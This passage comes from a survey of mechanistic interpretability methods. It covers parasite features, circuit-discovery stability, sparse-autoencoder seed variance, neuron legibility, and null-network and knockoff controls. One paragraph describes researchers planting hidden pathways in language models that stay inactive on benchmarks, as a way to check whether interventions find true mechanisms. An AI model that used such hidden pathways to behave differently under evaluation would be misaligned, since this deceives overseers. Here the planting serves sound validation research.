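
- **Other amounts:** They trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other amount up to 9, instead of 10. Every map reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%.
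- **Removal:** They deleted the two-dimensional subspace found by the original map. The model's accuracy on ordinary sums was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random subspaces of the same size gave an average of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points.

The first control is more informative. A carry would not change an answer by 3, so if a map can produce that change as easily as a change of 10, its success with 10 is weak evidence for the carry algorithm. The removal test also suggests that the model doesn't need the subspace, but other components may compensate for its removal. Neither control rules out a carry variable elsewhere in the model or in a non-linear form.

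A third task, also with Llama, linked the topic of a review to its sentiment. On new vocabulary, swapping the topic between food and entertainment changed the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" by 3.6, a factor of about 37 in the odds. The map was less precise in this task, because swaps within a topic also affected the sentiment.

### Differences from the earlier illusion

The subspace illusion requires one direction that has no effect on the output and another that hardly varies, whereas both directions of a parasite feature can be in normal use. If the gender neuron also helped the model choose between "he" and "she", it would no longer be disconnected, so removing the disconnected part of the diagonal would not expose the problem.

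Restricting the search to rotations doesn't rule out either problem. Makelov and colleagues found their MLP direction with a rotation, and *Parasite Features* proves a version of its theorem for rotations. That version requires that d exceed m + t and that inputs of the same class vary little along either direction. These conditions are stricter, which fits the fact that rotations failed on the carry task, but the results from GPT-2 Medium suggest that real models sometimes meet them.

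### Tests that could expose a false pathway

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that many common interventions produce unusual activations, often harmlessly, so unusual activations alone do not show that an intervention is misleading. The paper left open how to recognise the harmful cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to create cases with known answers. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could respond to interventions. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

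On a pronoun task, when the planted pathways relied on neurons operating outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mostly on those pathways. The distance between the changed activations and the nearest natural ones was worse than chance at identifying interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream, in which they forced all later neurons into the ranges they have in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the preference for that answer remained. This test ranked a false success above a genuine one 82–100% of the time (chance is 50%). When the planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range, the figure fell to 39–70% in the three larger models.

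In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for subject–verb agreement, in a search that excluded the genuine direction.

This test would miss the inert gender neuron. After the swap, the number coordinate is +1, as it is for any plural subject, so everything downstream looks normal. The model does choose verbs by number. The error in the explanation is the idea that gender sets the number.

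Replacing the whole state exposes this case. If we replace all the activations for "the man" with those for "the woman", the result is (2, −1), and the model still answers "is". We can't settle the carry question this way. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 21 + 60, the algorithm predicts 81 after we swap the carry, but replacing the whole state just before the answer also gives 81, because that is the source's answer. A better control for such cases is to train the same class of map to produce effects that the algorithm doesn't predict, as in the experiment with other amounts.

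## Repeated searches for circuits and features in trained language models

Researchers can also check an explanation by repeating the search for it on the same network with different inputs, a different random seed or a different method setting, and comparing the results. In language models, this replaces the complete enumeration of explanations that is possible in toy networks.

If searches on two sets of inputs find different circuits, the network may process those inputs differently. It may also process them in the same way, and the searches may differ only because the scores are noisy or because several circuits work equally well. To tell which is true, one has to test each circuit on the inputs used to find the other, since comparing the circuits' parts can't settle the question.

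### Copying rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this test on a copying task. The model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and must continue with the target. The rule is the same for every word, so the researchers could vary how common the words are without changing the task. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and matched the bands for word length. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency.

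They searched for circuits with ACDC, a method that goes through the connections (edges) between a model's attention heads and MLPs. For each edge, ACDC replaces the value it carries with the value from a corrupted input, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the output barely changes, ACDC leaves the edge out of the circuit. They ran the search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions with three fresh datasets each, which gave 75 circuits.

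The overlap in the table is the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Accuracy is the share of test sequences that a circuit completes correctly.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
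| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is tiny but statistically reliable in every model. In the largest model, the circuits found by two searches on the same band already differ in most edges, and changing the band adds little to that difference. The circuits still work almost as well on other conditions as on their own. The 70M model is a weaker test because even the full model copies only 30–67% of targets correctly.

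The researchers then looked for a core of edges shared across the five conditions. Edges found in all five recover 71% of circuit accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three recover at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters. The stricter rule probably fails because it excludes any useful edge that even one search misses.

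Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They report that adding edges "specific" to one band to the strict core helps other bands 81–97% as much as it helps that band. But in every model the gain on the circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, even though edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing elsewhere in the paper. The test seems to have added all the edges outside the core, not just the band-specific ones. If so, it repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer and doesn't show what the band-specific edges do on their own.

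Circuits also transferred unevenly between bands. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Results on a second task, subject–verb agreement, support this explanation, because circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Still, a circuit that loses 20 points on rare words isn't fully interchangeable with one that doesn't, even if the model uses a single mechanism.

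As a check that doesn't depend on ACDC, the researchers used interchange interventions, replacing the residual stream at the last word with its value from a sequence in another band. In models above 70M parameters, the output followed the source sequence at least 94% of the time, and same-band swaps did no better. But the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the 1.4B model. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so the swap would succeed whichever route the model had used to compute it.

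### How the evaluation can hide missing edges

When researchers test a circuit, they often keep every outgoing edge of each component that contributes at least one edge to it. The score then includes connections that the search rejected. This looser evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 points in the 1.4B model, from about 12% of targets copied to about 97%.

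Such a loose evaluation would make an incomplete circuit look complete. It would also give identical scores to circuits with the same components but different edges, so many circuits would look equivalent only because the evaluation ignores edges.

### A control with two planted rules

The transfer result would mean little if the same tests could never find a difference, so the researchers trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. The first token of the prompt indicates which rule applies. One rule is to find an earlier occurrence of the query word and copy the word after it, and the other is to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

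Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model. The circuit search gave very different results from those of the frequency experiment. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

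This shows that the tests can detect a large, clean separation, but they could miss a subtle one. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

There was a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. The researchers suspect that it comes from the corrupted values they used for deleted edges, because it vanished when they used zeros. In the three largest models, however, zeros left the circuits barely able to copy, so accuracy was too low for much of an advantage to appear. When the researchers used average activations, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, but the estimates for those three models were larger than with corrupted values (4.8 to 6.9 points). A slight specialisation therefore remains possible.

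Differences could also exist at levels the search didn't examine. ACDC makes one decision per edge for all word positions, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions. A single edge could also carry different features for rare and common words. The models' predictions do settle on the final answer in later layers for rare words than for common ones.

### Variance of a faster method

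The 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time. Faster methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients instead of testing it. EAP-IG, one of the most widely used, scores edges with integrated gradients, taking the corrupted input as the baseline. It averages each edge's scores over a dataset and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such circuits vary by resampling the inputs 100 times for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

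Part of this variation is present even when edge effects are computed exactly. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied across inputs by about half its mean. With the basic gradient method, EAP, the variation often exceeded the mean. Choosing edges by a cut-off then amplifies small changes in the scores, because an edge just above the cut-off in one sample may fall just below it in the next.

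The circuit found also depended on the search method's settings. On the task of completing a year with a later one, two versions of EAP-IG applied to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct returned circuits with 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about 20% of inputs, so neither could be preferred for its accuracy.

But many of the unstable circuits matched the model's behaviour poorly. On indirect object identification, the circuits found for the same model had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69–82% of inputs. None of them reproduces the behaviour, so they are not rival explanations of it. Méloux and colleagues accept that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

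Some of the instability is avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every step between the two inputs the same weight, even steps where the activation hardly changes. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first half of the path, where the output has slope 1, and by 1 in the second half, where the slope is 0. The output then rises by 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 4 by the average slope of ½ and gets 2. Their method, CEAP, weights each slope by the activation's change in that step and gets 3 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 3.

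CEAP provably ranks the branches of a sum correctly by their effect on the output, which EAP-IG may not do. In tests on four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across resampled datasets at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar accuracy. A better estimate of these effects thus removed some of the disagreement between circuits without a new theory of what the model computes.

### Circuits that depend on the prompt

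Other differences between circuits are too systematic to be sampling noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, and the prompts fell into two groups of sentence templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

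*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) went further by examining the signals that components send one another. For every attention head that matters to the answer, the method finds the earlier components and the directions in activation space that make the head attend to a particular word. It needs one run of the model per prompt and no corrupted inputs.

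They applied it to indirect object identification with two orders of names. The recipient is named first in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" (Justin) and second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" (Kelly). GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters that matched the order of the names, and wording had no clear effect. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many small clusters that matched the wording instead.

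In GPT-2, both clusters use the same head in layer 9 to copy the name, but the signals that reach it point in partly opposite directions. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark the name with a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, that feature can't identify the name, and the signals seem to reflect more general patterns of repetition. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only suggestive, but the difference in direction doesn't depend on them.

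*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already found subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2, using SAE features. The split by name order may not extend to newer models, though. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), both orders fell into one cluster for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama model, while passive sentences mostly formed another.

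It is unclear whether these clusters reflect different computations. They follow the order of the names in the prompts, so they must come from the inputs rather than noise. But word frequency also had a systematic effect on circuits in the copying task, and those circuits still transferred. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuits from one cluster work on prompts from the other. Their best evidence for different computations is the change in signals, which is closer to a difference in computation than a change in the list of edges. Comparing components can miss this change, since a head can appear in both circuits and receive different information in each.

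### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Repeated searches for features also give different results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the SAEs were trained on the same activations in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

Each latent in an SAE has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once between encoder directions and once between decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

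For an MLP in Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Larger SAEs also overlapped less when the model stayed the same, so this difference doesn't show that larger models have less reproducible features. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

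Many unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A latent with a good description may therefore not appear in another run, and a single SAE probably misses many features that people would find meaningful.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest that their results may differ because the earlier work used smaller SAEs and a different method of enforcing sparsity. Their own SAEs kept only the k most active latents (TopK), whereas older ones penalised the total activation. In their experiments, SAEs of the older kind also overlapped more across seeds.

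### Which features return

In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had one in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several features match the same one.

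Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8% but no further. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison used this ratio because unstable features fire less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones, so unstable features may mostly track fragments of spelling.

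In each run, the features that fail to return in other runs together occupy nearly the same subspace. This resembles the rotation problem, where the data determine a plane but not the axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in almost every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

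The 20 features in that example were real, since the researchers had used them to generate the data, so an unstable feature can be a poor description of something that exists. The experiment shows one possible cause of instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a language model.

### Making features more consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritize consistency. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs. This is compatible with the lower shares above, which measure the proportion of latents that pass a threshold rather than average similarity. On synthetic data, they found that consistency reliably indicated how well an SAE had recovered the true features.

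Several groups have since changed how they train SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction. With this change, SAEs for Gemma 2 2B became more similar across seeds. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised large weights. In Pythia-70M, the share of live latents common to three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

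However, most of the latents died under that penalty. At one sparsity setting, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The percentage of features that were shared rose more than tenfold, to 35%, but their number only roughly doubled, from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features. Steering with the surviving latents succeeded more often, in 13.0% of attempts compared with 6.3%, though this counts only latents for which they obtained a valid description.

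Runs can also agree because of how researchers set them up. "Archetypal" SAEs must build their directions from examples in the data, a constraint meant to find better features, and they had seemed especially stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traced this stability to their starting values, which were the same in every run, rather than to the constraint. On a vision model, the difference between runs was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs and 0.243 for archetypal ones, but only 0.068 for ordinary SAEs that all started from the same cluster centres.

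If two runs of a search return different features, part of the result depends on the run, and neither list can be complete. If they return the same features, the cause may be the network, but it may also be the starting values, the data or an assumption built into the method. The choice of sparsity rule can also affect how stable the features are. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs of the older kind had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with about the same number of active latents.

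Agreement between repeated searches is more informative when the searches differ in more than the random seed, because fewer shared choices could have caused it. Agreement still can't replace an intervention or a test against known features.

### Using the network's own neurons

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* questions whether researchers need to learn new features at all. It argues that individual neurons are the natural units of a network and that most of them are already legible.

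If this is right, the choice of features becomes much narrower. An SAE can place its directions anywhere in activation space, whereas an MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. Take two neurons with inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we rotate the axes 45 degrees clockwise, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get 1 and −1. The rotated axes hold the same information but don't describe the same layer. Only reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive factors preserves a ReLU layer's computation.

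A list of neurons needs no training, so every researcher gets the same one. But this agreement is evidence about the mechanism only if there are independent reasons to choose neurons as the units.

Cammarata offers two such reasons. The first comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that helped convince many researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than for mixtures of unrelated ones. Superposition would predict that smaller networks mix more unrelated concepts.

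In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

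Many neurons that seem to have several separate functions may instead have started with one and gained related ones, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the string "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated.

The audit's percentages depend on judgement, and Cammarata notes that they change with how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job. If an auditor may link distant uses through intermediate ones, fewer neurons will look like arbitrary mixtures. A stricter test would use a neuron's description to predict its activity on new text, including weak activations, and then check by intervention whether later layers use the neuron as described.

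There is also evidence for the older view. Toy networks learn overlapping directions when features are sparse and dimensions are few, so superposition is at least possible. Language models can arrange days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two coordinates to describe and need not align with any neuron. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) still treat superposition as one of the field's core hypotheses, although they also list instability across seeds among the failures of SAEs. The retrained InceptionV1 doesn't resolve the question for language models, because a change of architecture may have altered how the network stores its concepts.

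The argument about activation functions also applies only where there are activation functions. None acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream, so there is no comparable reason to treat its axes as the right ones. Franco and colleagues cite work that traces circuits directly through MLP neurons, but their own method needs other directions to describe the signals between attention heads.

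Even complete agreement on the units would not determine the circuit. In the copying experiment, every search on a given model had the same candidate attention heads and MLPs, yet in the largest model two searches on the same band still found circuits that differed in most of their edges.

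## Untrained networks as a control

Even when repeated searches agree, the result may be unrelated to what the network learned. To check, researchers can run the same method on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. If the method explains the untrained copy as convincingly as the trained network, its success on the trained network is no evidence that the explanation reflects learning.

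Some of the structure in a random network is nevertheless real. Random weights still transform inputs consistently and usually keep different inputs distinct. If the word "terrible" always enters a random language model as the same vector, the activations will carry a consistent trace of it, which a method can correctly detect. The architecture also contributes structure. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which randomly initialised networks, fitted to a single image, could remove noise from it.

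### Saliency maps

A saliency map displays a feature attribution for an image as a picture, with each pixel's brightness or colour showing its score. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps change when the weights do. They replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random values one block at a time, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained after 17 steps. At each step they compared the new map with the original. They also tested smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

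The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, produced almost the same maps even when the whole network was random. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, also hardly changed.

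With integrated gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. A linear function shows how this can happen. Suppose three pixels have the values 0, 0 and 5. With the weights 2, −1 and 3, gradient times input gives 0, 0 and 15. With the random weights −4, 1 and −2, it gives 0, 0 and −10. The third pixel stands out in both maps because the other two have the value 0 and score zero whatever their weights are. The maps therefore look similar to anyone who ignores the signs of the scores.

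Convolutional networks can also produce plausible maps without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3×3 filter across the image, followed by a ReLU, and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at edges, so even a random filter traces the outlines of objects. The maps that failed the randomisation test closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

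A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each digit.

### What the saliency test can miss

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on how one draws the random weights. The paper suggests that randomisation may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, which would change a saliency map whether or not the original map was a good explanation.

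The test's outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test, so the result was no reason to prefer the gradient.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises the more basic problem that random noise maps easily get high scores. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would pass, because two noise maps are uncorrelated. The paper also argues that randomising some layers may barely affect the network's output, in which case a good explanation might correctly stay the same. The test can therefore detect a map that doesn't depend on the weights, but a map that passes may still be wrong.

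### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
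- a similar copy that kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input token, so that a word had no consistent representation

For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote descriptions of 100 latents, based on the text that activated them most. It then used each description to judge whether the marked words in a passage activated the latent. The scores for random transformers were close to those for trained ones and far from those for the version with noise as input. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random transformers.

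This may be because some latents respond to a single token wherever it appears. In one random copy of Pythia-6.9B, a latent in layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In the model before training, a latent in layer 12 fired on "trainers", whether the word meant people or shoes. A network can support such latents without learning, because the same token always enters the network as the same vector.

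Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. The SAE latents therefore differed between trained and random networks, but the average description score did not show this.

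Random weights can preserve sparse structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z contains the strengths of a few active features and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes only the directions, so an SAE may still be able to find the features. Random networks may also add sparsity. In toy experiments, Gaussian noise passed through a random two-layer network was almost as easy to reconstruct from a few latents as sparse data passed through the same kind of network. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

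The first version of their paper suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a network has learned. The revised version makes the weaker claim that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations, and it allows that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones. The revised claim fits the results on token spread better.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

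Another control keeps the trained network and randomises the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In a looser version, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

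| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. However, the "partly random" SAEs differ in how much training can change them. The looser version came closest to full training on reconstruction and descriptions, and it allows a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. An SAE with a fixed decoder can also learn when each latent should fire, so descriptions of its latents may be accurate. The results are better evidence that the tests are insensitive to the decoder's exact directions than that the SAEs learned nothing.

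### Explanations as statistical estimates

In *Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues place such controls in a general framework. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard analyses, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

They propose treating an explanation as an unknown parameter of a statistical model, to be estimated from recorded runs of the network. The question to be answered is an interpretability task, which, as defined in the first section, specifies the queries, the admissible explanations and the error measure. An interpretability method is an estimator that takes a finite set of queries and runs and returns an explanation, for example the one with the lowest average error. Researchers should report the estimate's uncertainty as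 a set of plausible explanations, which they can approximate by repeating the search on resampled data, as in the work on unstable circuits.

The last ingredient is a set of alternative hypotheses about where the result came from. Each one defines a family of null networks, which keep the architecture but lack the computation under study. They might have random weights throughout or in a single block. The researcher chooses a score, applies the method to the real network and to B null networks, and calculates

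p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p means that null networks rarely do as well. With 20 of them, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on linear probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each text, trained a probe on 1,000 examples with cross-validation and recorded its accuracy. They repeated this for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probe on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at least five copies matched each trained layer, since four would have given p = 5/101, just under 0.05. The probes on the random copies probably succeeded because the activations still reflected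 which words a review contained.

For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. Méloux and colleagues stress that the other layers also contain this information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the control measures what the trained model adds.

The contribution measured for a trained model depends on which weights are random in the null networks. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The null networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, which fell to about 38% after the random blocks. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly better than the null networks. Randomising the embeddings too would have measured the contribution of the whole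 model, including what the embeddings had learned.

The same test would catch the flexible alignment maps that reached a perfect IIA on untrained Pythia models, because p is 1 if every random copy scores 100%. But Méloux and colleagues overstate what the test guarantees when they write that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if the null networks have fully random weights. With a 5% threshold, up to one random network in 20 will still pass by chance, and a result that depends on training can still be the wrong explanation.

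### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

If a probe scores 80% on 1,000 independent test examples, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, it falls to about 0.13 points. More data reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't help distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions for every test performed.

Suppose a researcher initially gives the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} a probability of one third each in the network with two copies of X. All three predict every ordinary output correctly, so the probabilities are still one third after a million runs. Only the interventions on A and B described earlier can change them.

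Better error bars and comparisons with random networks therefore don't make an explanation identifiable. If several explanations answer the available questions equally well, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them. In this example, before any interventions, a researcher would report that either pathway suffices.

### Knockoffs for SAE features

Testing many features of one trained network can also produce false discoveries, because among thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is a synthetic decoy for a latent, generated without using the labels, that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original.

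1. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences, labelled positive or negative, through Pythia-70M and recorded the latents of an SAE at layer 3. Of its 32,768 latents, the analysis kept the 512 with the highest average activity.
2. For each latent, a Gaussian model of the activations generated one decoy.
3. A logistic regression with a sparsity penalty predicted the label from all 1,024 latents and decoys.
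4. Each latent received the score W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its decoy's coefficient.
5. The procedure selected latents with W ≥ t, using the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) was at most 0.1.

A latent that adds no information about the label is as likely to score below its decoy as above it. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many such latents lie above t. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed, about 25% of those tested.

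The target of 0.1 limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. This is an average over repetitions, so the share among these 129 latents could be higher. The guarantee also assumes that the decoys match the latents' joint distribution, which a Gaussian model can do only roughly. For example, one of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on 5% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian decoy is almost never exactly zero.

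Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't establish this. It may miss weak associations, and it measures whether a latent adds information beyond the other latents. If two latents always have the same activity, neither adds information to the other, even if both track sentiment perfectly.

The procedure thus tests which latents carry additional information about the sentiment label. It doesn't show what they represent or whether the model uses them, and Enkhbayar acknowledges both limits. It also doesn't show whether training produced them, because the latents and their decoys all come from the trained model. Sentiment probes performed about as well on copies of BERT with random weights as on the trained model, so some latents of an untrained Pythia might pass the knockoff test too.
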